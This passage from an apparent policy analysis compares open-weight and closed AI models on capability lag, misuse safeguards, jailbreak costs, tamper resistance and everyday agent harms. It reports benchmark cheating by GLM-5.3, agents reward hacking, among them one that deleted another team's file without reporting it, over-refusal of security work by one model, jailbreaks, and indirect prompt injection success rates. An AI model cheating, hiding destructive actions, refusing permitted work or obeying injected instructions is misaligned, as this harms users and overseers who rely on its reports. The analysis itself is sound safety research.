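SWE-bench Verified is public, but CAISI has never published PortBench. If a benchmark's tasks or answers end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model may score well from memory. A developer can also legitimately train a model on close imitations of the public tasks, but this raises the score more than the general ability. PortBench avoids both problems, and on it CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, although GLM-5.2 had matched that model at hacking. PortBench is also harder, and harder tests tend to produce wider gaps between models, so contamination may not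 account for the whole difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, had almost the same pair of scores as GLM-5.2.

Epoch AI has seen the same pattern on other private benchmarks, and therefore expects its own index to understate the true lag. The effect is largest in a 2025 test on WeirdML, a set of 19 deliberately odd machine-learning problems. The test compared open-weight models with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open-weight model had matched o1-preview on WeirdML after 11 months.

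Other measures show open-weight models catching up with o1-preview much earlier. On the index that Raschka used, DeepSeek-R1 had caught up when it came out in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview's release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran a selection of popular benchmarks for *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and found that R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. Estimates of the lag therefore range from about four months to more than eleven, depending on how unusual the test was.

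Results from ordinary work look more like those from the unusual tests than those from the popular ones. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, which they attribute partly to better software around the model. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding, where the closed models did best.

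A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules of the test. Pogorelec (2026) describes how the security firm Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing this, in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

### Reasons the true lag may be shorter

These problems all make open-weight models look better than they are, but testers can also make them look worse by putting too little effort into elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, for instance by finding the right instructions or building a harness, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. AISI did no elicitation specifically for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI found that using the wording Z.ai recommends for maths questions raised scores on the maths benchmarks by 5 to 10 per cent.

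The effect may be larger in bug-finding. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder programs, and that a good harness closed most of the gap. Attackers can build harnesses too. A lag measured with a plain setup therefore indicates when an open-weight model could do something easily, but a skilled group may achieve the same result sooner.

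Price matters as well, because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, while an attacker's budget is in money. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help a great deal on tasks where success is partly luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

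### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements count the lag from when a closed model becomes available, even if only to a few customers. Its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the general release of Fable.

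The lag behind closed developers' private models can therefore be several months longer than the published figures if it is counted from the end of training. Developers of open-weight models also take time between training and release, so adding the closed developers' whole delay to the published figures would overstate the lag. The extra time helps safety work only if the closed developer uses it, for example to warn software makers about what is coming.

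Estimates of the lag also depend on whether they count restricted releases. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI includes it when measuring the closed frontier in hacking, whereas Raschka counts only publicly available models.

### Why the lag is months rather than years

The most obvious reason open-weight models lag is computing power. The strongest of them are mostly Chinese, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

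But a follower needs much less computing than a leader does. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150.0. In 2024, Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. That is more than six times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, but Llama scored 128, about 20 points lower.

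Much of that saving comes from better methods, which spread between developers. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which one developer makes an advance and sells a model based on it, then rivals work out what it did and copy it. Rivals can sometimes see the advance coming from published research. OpenAI had published work on rewarding the individual steps of a model's reasoning before it released o1-preview, and by the middle of 2024 every major developer was publishing research on letting models think for longer.

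Followers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Developers first produce a base model through a very large training run on text, then teach it to carry out tasks in post-training. Iozzo compared GLM-5 with GLM-5.1, which share a base model, and found that GLM-5.1 matched Opus at finding bugs. The difference came from post-training. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking ability also emerged during post-training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

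### Distillation

A more contentious explanation is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and uses them as examples in post-training. This saves the developer much of the work of discovering how to solve the problems. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but closed developers forbid customers to build rival models this way.

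OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that year that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers.

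The accusations, if entirely right, show that distillation happened but not how much it helped. Outsiders cannot check the accusers' account records, and the accusers have a commercial interest in the matter. Cloutier and colleagues mention distillation as one reason secrets do not last but do not estimate how many months it saves.

The test results do not show whether open-weight models learned mainly by imitating closed models' answers. A model trained that way would probably do well on familiar tasks and worse on unfamiliar ones, as the open-weight models do, but training on tasks modeled on public benchmarks would produce the same pattern. The rise of GLM-5.3 is also hard to interpret. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likens its ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could have copied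 because Anthropic restricted access to it. But any customer could use GPT-5.5, which scored nearly as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index.

How much time distillation saves followers matters for safety policy. If it saves a lot, closed developers can lengthen the lag themselves by catching fraudulent accounts and limiting their riskiest models to a small group of users. If followers rely mostly on published methods and their own experiments, those measures will have little effect.

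### The extra wait for a model that runs at home

The largest open-weight models are costly to run, so people who want to use their own computer have to wait until somebody builds a smaller model with the same ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

A criminal group that can rent larger machines doesn't have to wait, but people with little money or skill do, so they have a reason to try a closed model first.

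### Whether the lag is shrinking

The measurements that cover more than one period disagree about the direction.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, hacking tests | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues, popular benchmarks | 8.5 months (catching o1-preview) | 4.8 months (catching Opus 4.5) |
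| Raschka, general index, at release | 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024); 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3); 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |

The rise in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag from three months to four is too small to mean much, because Epoch's choice of rule alone moves the 2026 figure by two months. Raschka's numbers go up and down with each release. The fall in AISI's estimate is better evidence, since one institute measured both periods, but the later range depends heavily on a single model.

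Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a closed model that could do something new, and find that the time open-weight models took to match that first model halved with each era. Three eras are little evidence for a general rule, and the result also depends on how quickly closed developers release new models. By the study's figures, a new frontier model arrived every 120 days on average in the second era and every 51 days in the third. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up in the second era, a little over two release intervals, and 4.8 months in the third, nearly three intervals. They matched the era's first model sooner in the third era, but by then closed developers had released at least as many newer models as in the second.

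In hacking, too, open-weight models were only a short time behind closed ones in 2026 but scored much lower. AISI measured a shorter lag in July, although in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. On ExploitBench, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in June, against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps.

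Open-weight models came close to closed ones within months. CAISI measured Kimi K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench. Z.ai then reported 54 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 78 per cent for the newer Mythos 5. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a different benchmark, which tests only whether a model can find weaknesses.

The evidence does not suggest that the lag will soon vanish or grow to several years. For hacking, the estimates by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI since the start of 2025 all lie between four and ten months.

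## Preventing deliberate misuse: the least protected capable model

A person who wants a model's help with a crime needs only one model that will give it. A determined person who knows which models exist and can run one privately can ignore the well-protected ones. Against such a person, protection from misuse is closer to a weakest-link good than anything else frontier safety work provides.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI applies the same reasoning to closed models. An attacker refused by one model will probably try several more until one complies, they settle for something less ambitious, or security staff notice them. So looking for a weak closed model carries some risk of being caught, even when the models are badly protected. Someone running a private copy of an open-weight model avoids that risk because no provider is watching.

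### Only capable models count

The simple minimum is too pessimistic, though, because it counts thousands of small models that have no meaningful safeguards but are not capable enough to enable any serious harm.

Let cᵢ be the ability of developer i's best model, c* the threshold, and sᵢ the strength of that model's safeguards on a scale from 0 to 1. The protection G against a determined attacker is then

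G = min { sᵢ : cᵢ ≥ c* }

or the lowest safeguard score among the models that have reached the threshold. While no model has reached it, G is 1, because no model can help.

Suppose the models from the four developers in the earlier example have ability scores as well as safeguards. A model needs a score of at least 100 to help with some attack, and every developer's models improve over half a year.

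| Developer | Safeguards | Ability in January | Ability in April | Ability in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 102 | 108 | 114 |
| B | 0.8 | 96 | 101 | 107 |
| C | 0.6 | 88 | 92 | 97 |
| D | 0.1 | 90 | 96 | 102 |
| **Protection G** | | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.1** |

In January only A's model can help with the attack, so any change in A's safeguards changes G by the same amount. By April B's model has also crossed the threshold. Improving A's safeguards would no longer raise G, because the attacker would choose B's model, but letting them slip to 0.1 would lower G to 0.1. D's model crosses the threshold in July, and from then on A's safeguards could drop to D's level without making this attacker's work any easier. C's mediocre safeguards don't matter in any of the three months because its model never crosses the threshold.

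A model's overall score is a poor guide to whether it has crossed the threshold for dangerous capability. ExploitBench gives credit for each step towards an attack on a browser, so CAISI's figure of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 includes partial credit. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 tasks when the American and British institutes tested it in July 2026. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

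Kimi K3 was therefore below the threshold in that test for a criminal who needs the model to do everything, but it may already have been useful to one who can finish the job by hand. Lawfare draws the same distinction for open-weight models in general, which cannot run a whole hacking campaign on request but do speed up the work of experts. The threshold depends on the attacker as well as the attack, so an open-weight model may cross it for skilled people long before it does for beginners. Open-weight models can also cross the threshold within a single release. Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks.

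### How unequal the safeguards are

GLM-5.2 was trained to refuse harmful requests, and CAISI tested those refusals on a copy that it ran on its own servers. CAISI sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 messages each. The tasks involve real work on attacks but include no statement of bad intent, and the model never refused. Its refusals apparently depended more on what users admitted they intended than on what they were building, so they would mostly stop people careless enough to reveal bad intent.

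In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted against the safeguards as much as a correct one. It left the model's refusals in place, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

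The nonprofit SaferAI found a wider gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. These results are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks, like those from ExploitBench, did not state a malicious purpose. Anthropic's caution also seems to have a drawback, since a model that refuses nearly every such task will refuse many security professionals too.

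Closed models also differ greatly in how much it costs to jailbreak them. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four of them, looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for an attack that worked in every field tested and $24 for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost of finding one above $14,000.

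If all four models are above the threshold for some attack, a determined attacker can use Grok, whose safeguards are the easiest to break. Anthropic's and OpenAI's extra effort then does little against that attacker, even in a world without open-weight models. The sceptical argument therefore applies to any capable model with weak safeguards, and open-weight models are the hardest case to fix. xAI can still make Grok harder to break, because FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do the same once altered copies are circulating.

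The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools and little expertise. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many jailbreaks. Governments and large criminal gangs could easily afford $14,000, but they would have to spend it on a service whose owner can ban them, and the figure does not include that risk.

### Where blocked attackers go

So far the attacker has been someone who switches models without hesitation. The third premise of the sceptical argument is the behavioural claim that would-be attackers in general do the same.

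Displacement is the share of blocked misuse that moves to another model instead of being given up. Suppose a safeguard blocks b attempts, a share d of them moves elsewhere, and each of those does on average a fraction q of the harm it would have done with the original model. Measured in attempts, the safeguard prevents

b(1 − dq)

If A blocks 90 attempts, 60 per cent of them move to D's model (d = 0.6), and that model is half as useful to the attackers (q = 0.5), A has prevented the equivalent of 63 attempts. The sceptic's claim that A's safeguards prevent nothing once D has crossed the threshold holds only if d and q are both 1. If d is 0, A has prevented all 90 attempts, and the attempts that different developers block add up, as in a summation good.

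OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an unusually well-documented case of apparent displacement. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found one of the report's hashtags on several platforms, alongside memes that did not appear to come from its models. The wider operation employed hundreds of people and ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own computers, but OpenAI does not establish which model, if any, took over the planning.

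The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. Its YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and according to the user, the platforms took down almost 200 of its social media accounts within days. Those removals probably limited the harm more than the refusal did.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These generators can run on a good home computer, and the offender wants a finished picture rather than help with a long technical project, so a closed service's refusal is easy to get around.

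Many hackers, however, have stayed with closed models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, when capable open-weight models were free to download. Some 69 per cent had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and 80 per cent had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Lawfare describes one hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

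Even the "uncensored" tools that criminals sell each other often depend on closed models. Google found that Xanthorox, whose sellers advertise it as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial services. The security company ThreatDown traced some of the most active malicious AI tools to mainstream providers. Check Point, another security company, observed criminals comparing the restrictions of different commercial services and exchanging advice on avoiding bans, instead of leaving those services.

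By contrast, the *Global Threat Intelligence Report* from Flashpoint, which monitors criminal forums and channels, concludes that criminals now produce malicious code and phishing messages mostly in closed environments of their own. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), Flashpoint went through 3.9 petabytes of material from the first half of 2026 and found more than 22 million posts that mentioned criminal AI toolkits. But mentions of these toolkits don't show whether criminals used them. The security company Rapid7 (2026) considers this market heavily exposed to hype and notes that some sellers repackage public models at inflated prices.

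Each of these observers sees different evidence of misuse. A developer can study abuse of its own service, while a company that reads criminal forums learns mainly what people there discuss and sell. No one receives usage records from copies of a model that people run privately. When a developer bans an account, it usually can no longer see what the person does, and OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead if the user had not come back.

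People can also divide their work between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that malicious groups increasingly appeared to use several. If a closed model refuses one task, a group may take that task to another model and keep using the closed one for translation or editing. Counting who uses which model would miss this shift.

The other unknown is b, the number of attempts that safeguards block. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, examined records that AI tools had left on criminals' machines. Most of the criminals got the models to comply without any sophisticated method. One user switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and that model completed the task. In another case, the model objected only after the user had the tools for an attack. The records came from cloud-based tools such as Claude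 Code and Gemini, so they cannot show how many criminals had moved to private models altogether. But they suggest that, in ordinary hacking, weak safeguards on closed models were as large a problem as displacement.

### Skill, cost and convenience

Moving to a private model takes some skill, some money and a lot of effort. Each keeps some people on closed services, though not equally.

People on Russian-language forums were already discussing how to misuse GLM-5.2 about a week after its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described those discussions, also told Axios that many of the AI-made attacks researchers had seen were not very good. He said criminals' ability to use models at scale had not caught up with their desire to. Biasini likewise found that novices produced tools with limited functions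 and then could not improve them, whereas experts got sophisticated results from the same kind of model.

Guru and colleagues gave each banned user a risk score and found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. This seems to contradict the previous point, but the score combines the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, and they say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A beginner can ask a model for something alarming and get a lot of help, yet still fail to break into anything.

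Hosting costs are a weaker barrier than they look, at least for people who are already criminals, because those who can break into servers don't need to rent them. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Rapid7 lists stolen AI accounts and hijacked access keys among the goods for sale.

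Criminals could also buy the skill they lack. Check Point saw people with private models offering to produce forbidden outputs for others, which would let a beginner avoid the technical difficulty and the cost. Earlier services like this mostly failed to deliver what they promised, and it is too soon to tell whether the new ones will do better.

Convenience may be the most underrated of the barriers. The operation behind the campaign against Takaichi had hundreds of staff and its own DeepSeek and Qwen models, yet one of its people still used ChatGPT to tidy up status reports, even though its American operator could read everything they typed. People can also use open-weight models through hosted services. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia,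 and DeepSeek offers its models through its own service as well as for download. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor and ban users much as a closed developer can, if it chooses to.

These barriers mostly hold back less dangerous people. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90 dabblers and ten experts, but 30 of the dabblers and all the experts find another model. The safeguard has stopped 60 of the 100 people. But if each dabbler would have done one unit of harm and each expert 20, the group would have done 290 units, and the safeguard has prevented only 60 of them, or 21 per cent.

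The third premise is therefore wrong about people who want to do harm as a whole, but close to right about the skilled and well-funded ones. Safeguards on closed models are more useful against mass fraud by ordinary criminals than against a government's hackers, so how much they reduce harm overall depends on which group does most of the damage.

### Protection that stays in the weights

If D's protections still worked once other people had its weights, the minimum would rise, and everyone would benefit. An open-weight developer can try to keep a model from learning what an attacker needs, so that the model stays below c* for that harm. The developer can also try to make the trained refusals harder to remove, which raises s.

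In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest (results summarised in Kim, *The Open-Weight Problem*, 2026). The filtered models scored close to chance on tests of dangerous biological knowledge and kept their general ability. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained these models further on 300 million tokens of the kind of material they had removed. The models still scored well below ones trained on unfiltered data from the start. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing that training required.

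Filtering works better than refusal training because refusals leave the knowledge in the model, where anyone who removes the refusals can reach it. An attacker with a filtered model has to supply the knowledge. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a harmful answer while the model is forming it, helped somewhat. But no defence the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

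A model with 6.9 billion weights is much smaller than the leading open-weight models. Casper and colleagues, who reviewed the field in March 2026, give several reasons why the result may not carry over to them. Larger models learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filters. The filters have to work in every language on the internet. They also remove harmless documents, and a capable model might work out dangerous facts from the harmless documents that remain. Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that its effect does not seem to last when developers remove only a narrow topic.

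Attempts to make the weights resist tampering have a patchier record. One approach is to imitate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model until the fine-tuning stops working. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model they trained this way kept its safeguards through thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning defeated the protection.

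Casper and colleagues consider making tampering laborious a realistic aim, but even that is harder than it sounds. A protection that stops 999 out of 1,000 attackers fails if the last one removes the model's safeguards and shares the copy. It still gains some time, and it protects fully if the few people able to break it keep the result to themselves.

For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss before its release in August 2025. They trained one version, with access to the web, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking puzzles. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight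 models.

OpenAI had in effect measured c after an attacker's best effort and judged it to be below c*. That is the right quantity to measure, but the result holds only for the attacks the testers thought to try. Someone may later find a better way to train the model or build better software around it, and by then nobody can withdraw the weights.

Testing of this kind was not routine in 2026. CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so its capability scores, too, may understate what a hostile expert could get from the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai responded to the hacking ability of the next version, GLM-5.3, by holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the controls. However, the added controls protect only against users who leave them in place.

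### Biology and hacking compared

Developers and testers usually mention biological and computer attacks together as the two major misuse risks, but the weakest-link argument applies to them differently.

A hacker works entirely on computers, can see whether an attack program runs, and can try again within minutes, so a more capable model quickly makes its user more capable. In biology a model can only advise. Someone still has to obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and find out whether it succeeded, and a beginner could fail at any of these steps even with perfect advice. It is therefore hard to tell when a model has become capable enough to help a beginner significantly, and reaching that point does not by itself make an attack easy.

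Those laboratory steps also give other people a chance to intervene. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can check what their customers order, whichever model the customers used. As in Varian's city with several walls, another defence can still stop someone who gets past a model's safeguards. Computer networks have other safeguards too, such as software updates and monitoring, but a hacker can try thousands of networks and attack the one with the weakest defences.

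Partial displacement is worth more in hacking, where many attackers each do limited damage, so halving their number would be a real gain. In the worst biological case, a single success could kill an enormous number of people, so it matters most whether the safeguards stop the most persistent attacker. But anyone who depends on a model for basic biology is not an expert, and some of those people would also struggle to set up a large private model or judge whether its advice was sound. Nobody knows how many would be determined enough to overcome both difficulties.

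Lasting protection also looks more achievable in biology than in hacking. Most users of a general-purpose model wouldn't notice if it knew little about making pathogens more dangerous, whereas defenders against hacking need the same knowledge as attackers. An open-weight developer could therefore raise the minimum level of protection in biology with only a modest loss of usefulness to its users. In hacking, each new open-weight model that crosses a capability threshold will probably leave determined attackers with almost no safeguards to overcome.

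## Everyday harms and accidents: benefits that add up with use

AI models also cause harm that nobody asked for. A programming agent deletes a folder its user still needed. A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose or a tenant the wrong deadline, or flatters someone in a crisis who needed to be challenged. A model writes code with a security flaw that a hacker finds a year later. These users did not set out to choose an unreliable model, and most do not know how reliable theirs is. When a developer makes such mistakes rarer, users have no reason to switch to a rival's model, so almost none of the harm is displaced to other models.

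Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An AI classifier sorted 3,607 of them and found that the agent was overeager in 43 per cent and did something destructive in 17 per cent. It rated 79 per cent of the incidents negligible or minor and 121 severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody verified the complaints, and there is no count of tasks that went well, so the collection shows what kinds of failure people report but not how often agents fail.

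AI developers have the least commercial reason to prevent harms that fall mostly on people who didn't choose the model, such as harms from insecure code.

### Harm per use

Let nᵢ be the number of times people use model i, and hᵢ the average harm per use. The total harm H is

H = Σ nᵢhᵢ

A developer that lowers its hᵢ prevents harm in proportion to nᵢ, whatever its rivals do. Protection from everyday harm is therefore a summation good, weighted by use.

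In this invented example, A's closed model has most of the market, and D's open-weight model is three times as likely to make a harmful mistake.

| Model | Uses per day | Harmful mistakes per million uses | Harmful mistakes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 90 million | 20 | 1,800 |
| D (open-weight) | 10 million | 60 | 600 |

If A halves its rate and D changes nothing, the total falls from 2,400 to 1,500 a day, or by 37.5 per cent. If only D halves its rate, the total falls by 12.5 per cent, even though D has the worse model. D's work still matters because someone who wants help with a tax return has no reason to remove a model's safeguards, and so benefits from whatever care D took.

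Improvements can also reach users quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's use has a half-life of about six weeks among customers of Vercel, which hosts web applications. A new version can soon account for much of a developer's traffic, whether it is safer or worse than the last.

### How use divides between open and closed models

Published figures for open-weight models' share of use in 2026 range from under 4 per cent to 79 per cent, mainly because they measure different things.

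Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from customers' applications to many different AI models, and it measures their use in tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June open-weight models had 29 per cent of the volume but still under 4 per cent of the spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by August they had 56 per cent of the tokens and 14 per cent of the spending. In October heise online (2026) reported that their share of tokens had passed 70 per cent.

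The software company Databricks counts the tokens that thousands of businesses send through its gateway. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that open-weight models' share of these tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open-weight share at 69.1 per cent on OpenRouter, where developers can easily switch models, but warns that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy.

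Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* found that only about one in eight of the enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway ran an open-weight model in June, so those few customers must have been sending the models a great deal of work. By contrast, the survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Half used both, and the open models reached finished products less often.

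| Source | What it counts | Date (2026) | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Tokens on its gateway | June | 29% |
| Vaughan-Nichols | Tokens on the same gateway | August | 56% |
| Vaughan-Nichols | Estimated spending on the same gateway | August | 14% |
| Blake | Tokens on Databricks' gateway | November | 30.9% |
| Tunguz | Tokens on OpenRouter | Undated snapshot | 69.1% |
| Constellation Research | Enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway | June | About one in eight |
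| Mozilla | Developers who use open models at all | September report | 79% |

Downloads would be a worse measure than any of these, because one downloaded copy may serve a million people and another may never run.

The formula depends on the number of uses and the stakes of each, which no source measures. Token counts are a rough substitute, since one long programming job can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. Spending might follow the stakes more closely. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that in April personal assistants accounted for 40 per cent of tokens and 20 per cent of spending, while coding agents accounted for 20 per cent of tokens and 22 per cent of spending. Vercel concluded that customers spend more where mistakes are expensive. But open-weight models are cheaper, so their share of spending would be low even if people gave them equally serious work.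 The price a company pays for a personal assistant also doesn't reflect the harm that bad advice could do to a lonely or ill person who relies on it.

The gateway figures also omit conversations in the big developers' own chatbot apps and most use of private copies. They show fairly well which models business software uses, but are a poor guide to which models vulnerable people talk to.

### How models behave as agents

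Evidence on harm per use, the other half of the formula, improved on December 1, 2026, when the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items private.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating on a task by passing the check without doing the job properly or by doing something off limits along the way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, running each variant five times.

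| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (closed) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (closed) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 62.8% |

The open-weight models did much worse than the best closed ones, but the two worst models were closed. A developer's effort seems to matter more here than whether it publishes the weights. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent with Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5, a bigger proportional drop than A's in the example. The margins of error are wide, though, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5.

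Open-weight models came last on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The victim is a user who has done nothing wrong. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3 per cent chance of following the hidden instructions at least once in 15 different attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had a 64.7 per cent chance. For two of Google's Gemini 4 models the figure was about 2.5 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. An attacker who plants such instructions on a popular page will catch vulnerable agents roughly in proportion to how many people use them. An attacker who targets individual companies may look for one with a weak agent, which brings back some of the weakest-link problem.

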